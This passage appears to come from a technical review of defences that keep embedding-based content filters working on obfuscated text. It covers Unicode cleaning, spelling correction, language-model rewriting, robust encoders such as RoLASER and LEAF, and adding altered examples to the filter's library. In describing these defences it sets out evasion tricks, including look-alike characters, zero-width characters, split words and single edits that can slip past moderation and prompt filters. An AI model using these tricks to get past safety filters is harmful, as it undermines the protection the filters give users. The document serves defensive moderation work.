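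The order of the steps matters because NFKC and the confusables data disagree on 31 characters. For example, NFKC turns the old-fashioned long s (ſ) into "s", while the confusables data turns it into "f". Look-alike mapping should also come before lowercasing, because the Cyrillic capital "Н" looks like a Latin "H", but its lower-case form, "н", doesn't look like "h".

Deleting invisible characters is the most reliable repair. In *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), documents altered with zero-width characters shared almost no three-character sequences with the originals, and cleaning restored 97% of the documents exactly.

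Spacing is harder to repair. A rule can join a run of single letters, but "hello wor ld" may get through all six steps because neither fragment is a single letter. A spelling corrector that handles the fragments separately might turn "wor" into "for" and leave "ld" unchanged. Another tool could join any neighbouring fragments that form a dictionary word, but it would also turn "to get her" into "together".

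### Trials of the character rules

*DeBERTa-ConPara* (Mady, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a set of cleaning rules on another detector of AI-written text. The rules replace look-alike characters with the ones they imitate, strip accents, delete invisible characters and collapse repeated spaces. The table shows the share of altered AI-written texts that the detector caught when it wrongly flagged 1% of human-written texts.

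| Training text | Incoming text | Look-alikes | Zero-width spaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaned | Raw | 11% | 1% |
| Raw | Raw | 86% | 74% |
| Raw | Cleaned | 97% | 97% |

The 97% in the last row equals the detector's score on unaltered text, so cleaning removed the effect of both alterations. Cleaning made little difference to the other ten kinds of alteration. On two English collections without altered characters, it left the scores unchanged to four decimal places.

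Cleaning the training data harmed the detector because it turned 35% of the rows from the main source of altered examples into duplicates of clean ones, so the detector never learned what altered text looks like. A filter with a frozen encoder avoids this problem because it has no such training, but its operator should apply the same cleaning rules to the library.

*Baszta* (2026) describes a cleaner for a Polish safety classifier that also joins spaced-out letters, collapses repeated ones and turns digits back into letters. It leaves web addresses, email addresses and numbers alone, which avoids the phone-number problem. Six alterations lowered the classifier's average F1 from 0.496 to 0.405. Cleaning recovered about three quarters of that loss and reduced the share of changed predictions from 8.7% to 3.0%. These are best-case results, because the developers wrote the cleaner to reverse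 alterations they had applied themselves.

Look-alike mapping also depends on a complete table. In *Semantic Superiority vs. Forensic Efficiency* (2025), a study of fraudulent business emails, one classifier's recall on altered emails was 93% with the full table and 51% with an empty one. Another classifier, based on word frequencies, stayed near 99% with either table.

The test closest to real moderation comes from Facebook. Bhalerao, Al-Rubaie and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Driven Mitigation of Adversarial Text Perturbation*, identified ten kinds of alteration from earlier research and public posts, and assigned a defence to each:

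| Defence | Alterations it covers |
|---|---|
| Rule for alternating characters | H.e.l.l.o; H e l l o; zero-width spaces between letters |
| Look-alike mapping | Hellô; several characters that together draw one letter, as in Hell() |
| Spelling-based word embeddings | Hel.lo; He llo; Hwllo; Hlelo; repeated or missing vowels, as in Heelloo |

The spelling-based embedding method first compares a word with about 385 index words. Each comparison divides the length of the shorter word by the edit distance between the two. A small network then turns the resulting list of numbers into an embedding, so words with similar spellings get similar embeddings.

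The researchers used these defences to detect posts that beg for likes and comments. They altered every word longer than two letters in the test posts. The table gives AUC. FastText is an older method that builds word vectors from short letter sequences.

| Classifier | Clean posts | Altered posts | Altered posts after both rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.713 | 0.612 | 0.649 |
| FastText, 10,000 training posts | 0.790 | 0.635 | 0.751 |
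| Spelling-based embeddings, with both rules | 0.704 | not reported | 0.673 |

FastText did better on altered posts than the spelling-based embeddings once it had the same two rules, so most of the practical benefit came from the rules. Bhalerao and colleagues instead emphasise how little those embeddings lost. The rules recovered about three quarters of FastText's loss but only a third of BERT's, probably because BERT's tokenizer still broke up the remaining misspellings. Many sentence encoders have the same weakness, so character rules alone may not be enough for an embedding-based filter.

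### Correcting the spelling

*When Is Noise Response Universal?* recommends spell-checking for embedding-based search without testing it. The best-known trial of the idea is older and used a classifier instead of search. In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) put a word recogniser in front of BERT. The recogniser receives each word's first letter, its last letter and an unordered count of the letters between them, so swapping two inner letters doesn't change its input for that word. It predicts the intended word from this input and the rest of the sentence.

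The researchers' program searched for the inner-letter edits that most impaired BERT's classification of film reviews. The recogniser had a vocabulary of 10,000 words, and the researchers tried three ways of handling any word outside it: leaving it unchanged, passing it to a second recogniser with a larger vocabulary, or replacing it with the neutral word "a".

| Defence | Words misread | Clean accuracy | One edit | Two edits |
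|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| Training BERT on harmful misspellings | – | 89.6% | 47.0% | 20.2% |
| Ordinary spell-checker | 11.2% | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| Recogniser, unknown words left alone | 10.2% | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
| Recogniser with a second recogniser | 6.9% | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Recogniser, unknown words become "a" | 10.6% | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

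The most accurate spelling corrector was not the most robust. An attacker has more chances to find a misspelling that works when the corrector can produce more distinct outputs, and replacing every unknown word with "a" leaves very few.

Replacing words the recogniser doesn't know is risky in a content filter, because slurs and new coded terms are often missing from its vocabulary. The replacement could delete the only harmful word in a message. In a second task, judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, it lowered accuracy on clean text from 89% to 84% because it changed correctly spelled names.

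### Merging similar spellings

Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Encodings*, group words that could produce the same typo and replace each one with the most common word in its group. For example, "at" and "abet" can both become "aet". If they share a group, there is no need to guess which one the writer meant.

The groups cover 100,000 common English words. A misspelling joins the group of the most frequent word it could have come from, and a string that isn't one typo away from any known word becomes a blank. Larger groups absorb more typos but lose more meaning. The method balances the two by looking for a grouping $C$ with a high value of

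$$\gamma\,\mathrm{Fid}(C)+(1-\gamma)\,\mathrm{Stab}(C),\qquad \mathrm{Stab}(C)=-\sum_w \rho(w)\,|B(w)| .$$

$\rho(w)$ is the frequency of word $w$, and $|B(w)|$ is the number of different groups its typos can fall into. $\mathrm{Fid}$ is higher when frequent words are in separate groups. The value of $\gamma$ was 0.3.

Grouping makes a guarantee possible because it leaves so few versions of a sentence. "The movie was miserable" has over 431 million versions with at most one typo per word. After grouping, only one version remained for 66% of film reviews, and for 25% of the texts in the least favourable of six tasks. In nearly all other cases, the researchers could run the classifier on every remaining version. The table gives average accuracy over the six tasks.

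| System | Clean text | Worst typos |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.2% | 6.6% or less |
| BERT with Pruthi and colleagues' recogniser | 78.2% | 35.3% or less |
| BERT with grouped spellings | 76.1% | 71.3%, guaranteed |

The two upper limits come from a partial search, which may have missed more damaging typos. The guarantee lowers accuracy on clean text by ten points. It covers one edit inside each word, but not changes to first or last letters, split words or look-alike letters from other alphabets.

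The same guarantee would hold for an embedding-based filter, since identical strings have identical embeddings. But accuracy on clean text might fall further, because Jones and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on grouped text, whereas a frozen encoder would receive sentences unlike those in its training data.

### Language models as cleaners

A language model can use the whole message to work out what a damaged word was. In the fact-checking experiment, GPT-4o's rewriting closed the gap between clean and misspelled tweets. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, tested a much harsher alteration. They inserted one, two or three invisible characters after every character of school maths problems and measured how many the models still solved.

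| Model | Clean | One inserted | Two inserted | Three inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4% | 88.5% | 80.0% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 96.4% | 79.8% | 52.2% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning | 95.6% | 57.5% | 7.0% | 2.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93.6% | 10.0% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

Qwen3-30B solved more problems when asked to write a clean copy of the text first. With one character inserted and reasoning switched off, it solved 43% of the problems by default, 66% when told to remove the meaningless characters, and 79% when also shown an example. The share of responses containing a correct clean copy rose from 22% to 82% and then 88%. Even with the example, 12% of its copies contained errors or left out something important. A filter that cleaned text this way would pass those faulty copies to the encoder.

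Longer text made the task much harder. The model handled the problems easily in clean form, but adding background text before them reduced its accuracy with one inserted character from 43% to as little as 5%. A cleaner that works on short chat messages may therefore fail on long posts.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones probably do better. The test also covers only inserted characters, and a simple rule can delete the invisible ones with almost no computation. It makes sense to run the rules first and use the language model for repairs that need judgement, such as misspellings and split words.

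Rewriting is slow compared with the other steps, though the 2026 measurements come from related tasks rather than from cleaning obfuscated input. In *LLM-Redactor* (2026), a system for removing private details from requests, having a local 3-billion-parameter model rephrase each request raised the median processing time from 14–28 milliseconds to 1.7–2.5 seconds. In *Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (2026), rewriting a flagged chatbot response took an average of 0.7 seconds with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 16 seconds with GPT-5, in addition to the 12 to 13 seconds a language model took to classify the request.

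If a model takes two seconds per message and handles one at a time, a million messages a day would keep 23 copies of it running around the clock. Processing messages in batches would reduce that number. An operator could also send the model only the messages that still contain unknown words after the rule-based steps.

### What cleaning can damage

Case and accents carry meaning that cleaning can remove. Lowercasing merges "US" with "us". Stripping accents turns the Spanish "año" (year) into "ano" (anus), which could trigger a false alarm. NFKC turns a superscript or subscript 5 into an ordinary 5, and the Unicode Consortium warns that NFKC "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text". *Data interference* (2025), a paper on preparing text collections for linguistic research, recommends keeping the original characters as metadata.

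Some languages need invisible characters. In Persian, deleting one of them changes a word meaning "a letter" into one meaning "names of". Malayalam and Sinhala also use them, and Sinhala needs one to display the name "Sri Lanka" properly. The Unicode Consortium specifies the contexts in which software should keep these characters, so a multilingual filter can delete only those that appear elsewhere.

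Look-alike mapping can turn ordinary Russian words into English ones. For example, it changes "сор" (litter) to "cop". A filter can avoid this by mapping only words that mix alphabets, such as "hello" with a Cyrillic "о", but it then misses English words written entirely in Cyrillic look-alikes.

Spelling correction assumes that every word has one right form. Sperduti and Moreo point out that "labor" and "labour" are both standard and that normalising text can erase dialect. A corrector can also miss a typo that forms a real word. In an example from Bhalerao and colleagues, a slip to a neighbouring key turns "like" into "lime", which a dictionary check would accept. They count 26 dictionary entries one letter away from "like". Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos (2020), in *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification*, give the example of "duck", which may be an ordinary word or a disguised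 swear word. Because only the context can distinguish the two, they trained a model to restore altered words using both their letters and the surrounding words.

People also have legitimate reasons to disguise what they write. Bhalerao and colleagues note that some do it to escape surveillance by repressive governments, and they urge anyone using their method to examine the ethics first.

### Checking both versions

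To limit the damage from bad repairs, an operator can embed both the raw and the cleaned text and keep the stricter verdict. With a threshold rule, the filter blocks a message if

$$\max(s_{\text{raw}},\,s_{\text{clean}})\ge\tau ,$$

where each $s$ is the highest similarity to a harmful example. If the cleaner deletes a harmful word or "corrects" it to a harmless one, the raw text can still trigger the filter. The cost is a second embedding and more false alarms. If the two versions alone have false alarm rates $f_{\text{raw}}$ and $f_{\text{clean}}$, the combined rate $f$ satisfies

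$$\max(f_{\text{raw}},f_{\text{clean}})\ \le\ f\ \le\ f_{\text{raw}}+f_{\text{clean}} .$$

With a false-alarm rate of 1% for each, the combined rate is between 1% and 2%. It should be near the lower end if cleaning leaves most ordinary messages unchanged. If the cleaner changes 10% of harmless messages and 3% of those newly trigger the filter, the rate rises from 1% to 1.3%. In 10,000 posts with the 2.7% harmful share found on Bluesky, that means about 126 false alarms instead of 97. The extra false alarms would mainly affect people whose writing the cleaner changes, such as dialect speakers and poor spellers. Raising $\tau$ would bring the rate back down, but the filter would then miss some of the altered texts that cleaning had helped it catch.

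Keeping the stricter of the verdicts on the original and cleaned text also preserves false alarms that cleaning would have removed. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, one detector wrongly labelled 98.5% of human-written documents as AI-written when they contained zero-width characters, and cleaning lowered this to 1.0%. Keeping the stricter verdict would have left the rate at 98.5% or higher. Using the cleaned version alone is better for repairs that involve no guesswork, such as deleting stray invisible characters from English text. Comparing both versions makes more sense for spelling correction and language-model rewriting, where the repair may be wrong.

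## Defences that change the encoder or the library of examples

Cleaning misses some alterations and damages some ordinary text. An operator can instead leave the text alone and train the encoder to give "Hell0 wrld" nearly the same embedding as "Hello world". In the margin condition, this training shrinks $\delta$, the distance an alteration moves the embedding. The operator can also add altered examples to the library, which shrinks $a$, the distance from the text to the nearest harmful example.

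### RoLASER

Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden (2024), in *Making Sentence Embeddings Robust to User-Generated Content*, started with LASER, a multilingual sentence encoder from Meta. They trained a new English encoder, RoLASER, to reproduce LASER's embedding of a clean sentence when RoLASER itself receives an altered version. LASER, the teacher, stays frozen. For a clean sentence $s$ and its altered version $s'$, the student minimises

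$$\lVert L(s)-R(s')\rVert^2,$$

where $L$ is LASER and $R$ is RoLASER. About 28% of the two million training sentences stayed unaltered, so the student also learned to match the teacher on clean text.

The distillation in the fact-checking experiment used nearly the same loss but didn't make its encoder less sensitive to typos, perhaps because the teacher often received altered text. RoLASER's teacher, LASER, always received the clean sentence. RoLASER's better results are consistent with that explanation, although the two experiments differ in many other ways.

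Software altered the training sentences by applying random combinations of twelve kinds of change. Six of these change words: slang, contractions, shortened names of days and months, and three kinds of abbreviation. The other six are neighbouring-key typos, common misspellings, sound-alike words, words that people with dyslexia often confuse, digits in place of letters, and added or missing spaces. Both encoders receive lowercased text, so capitals make no difference.

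For the main test, the researchers altered 1,012 clean sentences and used each altered version to search for its original. The search pool also held tens of thousands of near-copies that differed in, for example, a name or number. The table shows how often the search returned the wrong sentence. The last column is for c-RoLASER, a version that builds its word vectors from letters.

| Alteration | Example | LASER | RoLASER | c-RoLASER |
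|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits for letters | H3llo world | 68.6% | 3.0% | 12.6% |
| Added or missing spaces | Hel lo world | 22.8% | 2.5% | 19.7% |
| Neighbouring keys | Hwllo world | 19.6% | 7.1% | 13.5% |
| Common misspellings | recieve | 7.9% | 2.1% | 15.0% |
| Shortened days and months | Mon. for Monday | 2.1% | 0.4% | 11.5% |
| Random mixture of all twelve | | 13.2% | 1.2% | 15.7% |

RoLASER improved most on digit substitutions, probably because they follow a fixed pattern that a student model can learn. Slips to a neighbouring key are less predictable and remained the hardest alteration for RoLASER.

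The letter-based version did worse than RoLASER on every alteration and worse than the original LASER on most, even though it placed altered sentences about as close to their originals as RoLASER did. As in Hagen and colleagues' experiment, bringing clean and altered text closer together didn't guarantee better matching. The letter-based version also failed 11.5% of the time when the only change was something like "Mon." for "Monday", so most of its errors had little to do with spelling. Nishimwe and colleagues found that it reproduced LASER's embeddings of clean sentences less accurately than RoLASER did. They suspect it needed longer and better training, although it had already trained for 170 hours on eight graphics cards, about twice as long as RoLASER.

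RoLASER's gains were smaller on text written by real people. On 1,922 sentences from Reddit, wrong matches fell from 78 (4.1%) to 45 (2.3%). On 1,967 tweets, they fell from two to one.

Training barely reduced performance on clean text. RoLASER scored 69.6 on the STS-B similarity ratings, compared with 69.8 for LASER, and it did slightly better than LASER on three sets of tweets. Some of the overall improvement may come from the newer model design, since RoLASER has more than twice as many parameters as LASER. The researchers didn't train a student on clean text alone, which would have separated the effect of the design from that of the training.

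### LEAF

RoLASER learned from random alterations. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, instead trained CLIP's text encoder on edits chosen to do the most damage. Their method, LEAF, minimises

$$\sum_i\ \max_{S':\,d(S_i,S')\le k}\ \lVert f_0(S_i)-f(S')\rVert^2,$$

where $S_i$ is an image caption, $f_0$ is the original encoder, $f$ is the copy in training and $d$ is edit distance. The maximum picks out the altered caption whose embedding lies furthest from the original. They set $k=1$, so each caption differed by at most one character.

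Trying every possible edit would take too long, so LEAF tests a random sample. It tries a space at 50 random positions in the caption and picks the position where the space moves the embedding furthest. Then it tries 50 random characters there and keeps the one that moves the embedding furthest. On a small CLIP model, this took 3.2 seconds for 128 captions, while two versions of a more thorough search took 15 and 118 seconds. The resulting encoders were almost equally robust.

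The search also rejects any edit that creates a new English word, because a single letter can turn a "stop sign" into a "shop sign" or a "bear" into a "beer". An encoder trained on such edits learns to ignore real differences in meaning. CLIP's accuracy at recognising ordinary photographs by comparing them with class names fell from 74.7% to 65.5% without this rule, but only to 72.6% with it. A content filter needs the same protection, since a harmless word may be one letter away from a harmful one. But the rule also keeps LEAF from training on typos that form real words, such as "lime" for "like".

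#### Matching news stories to topics

In the main text test, CLIP sorts news stories into four topics by comparing each story's embedding with one stored image per topic. This works like a nearest-neighbour filter with a library of four items. A thorough search is then run on each story for the single-character change most likely to make CLIP misclassify it.

In a CLIP model whose image encoder had already been made robust, LEAF raised accuracy on the altered stories from 44.5% to 63.2% (the paper's text gives 63.3%). With the ordinary image encoder, LEAF raised accuracy on the altered stories from 44.7% to 60.1% and lowered accuracy on clean stories from 74.4% to 73.9%.

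Training on random one-character edits gave 54.4% accuracy, so the search for damaging edits accounts for nearly half of the gain from 44.5%. Allowing two edits per caption during training raised accuracy on altered stories only slightly, to 63.5%, and lowered accuracy on photographs by another two points. Larger CLIP encoders weren't more robust. The largest in this test started at 35.8% and reached 47.4%.

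One version of the test is closer to a text filter because it compares text only with text, matching stories to stored phrases such as "Business News". Accuracy on clean stories was only 54.8% before retraining and 53.5% after. On altered stories, it rose from 17.9% to 34.7%. Random guessing would get 25%, so a single well-chosen character made the original encoder worse than guessing, and the retrained one was only moderately better than guessing.

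#### More edits, image search and image generation

LEAF trains on single edits, but it also helps against several. On news stories, its accuracy was higher than the original encoder's at every edit distance tested, up to five. The original encoder's accuracy was close to zero with four or more edits.

The next table shows results for captions given to Stable Diffusion 1.5. The cosine columns compare the embeddings of the clean and altered captions. The picture scores, from a separate CLIP model, measure how well the image matches the original caption. The researchers searched for the worst edits separately for each encoder.

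| Edits | Cosine, original encoder | Cosine, LEAF | Picture score, original encoder | Picture score, LEAF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 31.5 | 31.0 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.87 | 27.5 | 28.0 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.73 | 23.0 | 25.2 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 19.5 | 22.6 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.49 | 17.4 | 20.3 |

After one edit, LEAF's embedding stays much closer to the original, but the picture is only slightly better, though the difference between the pictures grows with more edits. Even LEAF's cosine of 0.87 is well below the 0.98 that guaranteed a block in the earlier example, so an edit found by search could still defeat a filter that uses LEAF.

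LEAF also helped find photographs from captions. With two edits to the caption, the right photograph ranked first in 40.2% of searches, up from 30.7%. With clean captions, the share fell slightly, from 49.1% to 48.7%. A larger CLIP model gained about as much on altered captions but lost more on clean ones, falling from 60.6% to 56.0%. These models also had retrained image encoders, which may have caused some of that loss.

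#### Updating the filter and the generator together

Installing LEAF in the generator but not in the prompt filter could make the system less safe, because the generator would then handle misspelled harmful prompts better than the filter. This is an inference, since Abad Rocamora and colleagues mention content filters as a use for CLIP but didn't test one on prompts. The possible risk is a good reason to update both components at once.

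The operator would also need to re-embed the library, because LEAF only approximately preserves CLIP's embeddings of clean text. On a sample of news stories, the average squared distance between the old and new embeddings was 6.8, compared with 58.4 for the worst permitted edit under the original encoder. The square roots of these figures imply that changing the encoder moves a clean text about a third as far as the worst edit does. If the operator kept the old library embeddings, this shift would use up part of the filter's margin even for text with no misspellings.

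### Models that read characters

RoLASER and LEAF both keep a subword tokenizer, so a typo still changes the tokens and the encoder has to learn to compensate. Some models avoid this problem by reading characters directly. The best-known example in moderation is the toxicity classifier that Lees, Sorensen and colleagues built for Perspective and describe in *A New Generation of Perspective API* (2022). It shows how a character-level model performs in a live service, though it isn't an embedding-based filter.

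The model reads bytes, the numbers computers use to store characters. At each position $i$, it considers blocks of one to four bytes, gives each block a vector $x_{b,i}$ and a weight $p_{b,i}$, and adds them up:

$$\hat x_i=\sum_{b=1}^{4}p_{b,i}\,x_{b,i},\qquad \sum_b p_{b,i}=1 .$$

The model learns how much weight to give each block of characters, so it can group characters flexibly instead of looking up pieces in a fixed vocabulary. A wrong letter mainly affects the blocks around it.

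Lees and colleagues tested the byte-reading model on English comments in which they had replaced letters with readable substitutes, such as "4" or "@" for "a". They altered between 0 and 50% of the letters, in steps of 10 percentage points. They compared the model with the previous version of Perspective and two subword models. None of the four had been trained specifically on this kind of obfuscation. All four performed about equally on clean comments and got worse as more letters were replaced, but the byte-reading model did best at every rate above zero. The results were published only as a graph.

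They then trained the new model and one of the subword models on comments with 30% of the letters altered. The byte-reading model recovered fully, to an AUC of 0.860. The subword model reached 0.845, about 0.02 below its score on clean text. Training on altered examples restored most of the subword model's lost performance, and reading bytes added a smaller benefit.

The byte-reading model had an AUC of 0.977 on ordinary English comments from Perspective's traffic, slightly below the 0.982 of a subword model pretrained on the same collection of comments. Reading bytes also makes the input much longer, which normally slows a model down. Lees and colleagues shortened the sequence inside the model. In load tests, a version with 102 million parameters had a median response time of 45 milliseconds while handling 1,000 requests per second on one chip.

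Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs Perspective, launched a larger version of it for ten new languages in December 2021. English and the other existing languages kept their older models at first. Jigsaw will keep the service running only until December 31, 2026, and offers customers no help in moving to a replacement, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

The wider evidence on character-level encoders is mixed. CANINE lost less quality than subword encoders in the Amazon experiments, but c-RoLASER did worse than its subword counterpart. Avoiding the tokenizer seems to help only if the model is also well trained.

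### Comparing spellings directly

*LEA* (2023) keeps the tokenizer but adds spelling information to a cross-encoder, a model that scores the similarity of two texts by processing them together, without producing a separate embedding for each. Attention, which relates words to each other, normally depends on what the model has computed from the tokens. LEA adds a bias based on how similarly the words are spelled. If one text contains "cabbage" and the other "cababge", the bias links the two words even though their tokens barely overlap.

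On five datasets for matching product descriptions, LEA consistently improved results on noisy text and remained competitive on clean text. It also helped with longer sentences in two other tasks, including paraphrase recognition. The benefit was greatest for short descriptions with little context, which is encouraging for filtering chat messages and image prompts.

However, a cross-encoder can't replace the encoder in an embedding-based filter. As *Evaluation of Semantic Answer Similarity Metrics* (2022) explains, a cross-encoder needs both texts at once, so an operator can't compute anything for the library in advance. With Xiaohongshu's 40,000 cases, each new post would need 40,000 runs of the model. LEA is more practical as a reranker for the few neighbours that an ordinary encoder finds.

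### Choosing an encoder defence

The table compares the four methods. "New alterations" means ones that differ from the training examples.

| Method | Effect on clean text | Evidence on new alterations | Cost to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoLASER | Almost none | Fewer errors on real Reddit text | About 690 GPU-hours of training; embed the library again |
| LEAF | 0.5 points lost on news, 3 on photographs | Helps with up to five edits after training on one | Training on one graphics card; embed the library again; update the generator too |
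| Perspective's byte-reading model | Slightly worse on English comments | Best of four models without training on obfuscation | Pretraining on billions of comments |
| LEA | Competitive | Better on noisy product descriptions | One model run for every pair of texts |

LEAF looks the most practical for an image service that already uses CLIP. The choice is less clear for a text filter, because RoLASER started from an old encoder. Nobody has shown that the same training would help a recent embedding model built on a large language model, which may already handle ordinary typos well.

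The main uncertainty is how well a trained encoder handles alterations that were not in its training data. Researchers often use the same software to create training and test typos. *Analysing the Robustness of Dual Encoders for Dense Retrieval Against Misspellings* (2022) did this for search queries because no large collection of real misspelled questions existed, and RoLASER's detailed results come from the same twelve alterations it was trained on. Such tests show that an encoder has learned those alterations, but people who want to evade a filter can choose others. *LEA* similarly criticises training on artificial noise because it mostly helps with text that resembles the training examples.

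RoLASER's training didn't include look-alike letters from other alphabets. A mapping table can repair many of these with little computation, so it makes sense to keep such character rules and use a retrained encoder for the misspellings that remain. An operator who does both should train the encoder on text already cleaned by those rules, since that is the kind of input it will receive.

### Adding altered examples to the library

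An operator who can't retrain the encoder, perhaps because it is available only as an online service, can still add copies of each harmful example to the library, altered with typos, split words or look-alike characters. There seems to be no published trial of this for an embedding-based filter. The closest evidence comes from Class-RAG, where adding ordinary examples to the library improved results more on clean prompts than on altered ones. The likely effects of adding altered copies therefore have to be worked out from the geometry of the embeddings.

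#### Coverage and size

Storing every possible alteration is impractical. A text of $n$ characters from an alphabet of $m$ has up to

$$n(2m-1)+m$$

versions that are one edit away. For a 40-character message made of letters and spaces, that is 2,147. With two edits, there are roughly two million. Adding every one-edit version to a library of 40,000 such messages would produce about 86 million embeddings. At 768 numbers each, stored in four bytes apiece, they would take up 264 gigabytes instead of 0.12.

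Adding a sample of eight altered copies of each example would bring the same library to 360,000 embeddings and 1.1 gigabytes, which an ordinary server can search quickly. The operator would embed the copies only once, and embedding each incoming message would take no more computation than before.

One stored misspelling could catch many others if misspelling a word has much the same effect on the embedding as deleting it, as the Amazon results tentatively suggested. "How to grow cababge" and "how to grow cabbgae" would then both have embeddings near that of "how to grow". If each misspelling of "cabbage" instead moved the embedding in a different direction, a few stored copies would protect against only the misspellings they contain.

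#### False alarms

A stored copy whose embedding has lost the key word would also lie close to harmless texts. If a filter forbade questions about growing cabbages, a stored embedding near "how to grow" could also block questions about tomatoes. The more misspellings a copy covers this way, the less it can distinguish harmful texts from harmless ones.

Under a threshold rule, adding harmful examples can only raise a message's highest similarity, so the filter still flags every message it flagged before and may flag more, including harmless ones. To limit new false alarms, the operator can test each new example against a large sample of ordinary messages before adding it, and discard any that match too many.

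If the library includes altered copies of only the harmful examples, a harmless message with bad spelling may be closer to a misspelled harmful example than to any correctly spelled harmless one. Adding altered copies of harmless examples should reduce this problem under a voting or classifier rule, but it does nothing under a threshold rule that uses only harmful examples.

Copies can also distort a vote. If a filter uses 16 neighbours, one harmful example and its eight copies could make up nine of them and decide the result. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, near-duplicates sharply reduced their system's F1 score, which suggests that this is a serious risk. The operator can avoid it by counting an example and its copies as one neighbour. Class-RAG would need the same rule, because otherwise both of the unsafe examples it retrieves could be versions of the same prompt.

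#### Which copies to add

Altered copies of an example are useful only if the alterations survive cleaning. If the filter lowercases text and deletes invisible characters, copies that differ from the original only in capitalization or invisible characters become exact duplicates of it.

The safest examples to add to the library are probably altered texts that moderators have already found on the service. They show which spellings people use, and a threshold filter is certain to catch an exact repost. A person who changes the spelling again may still get past the filter, but moderators can add that version too once they find it.
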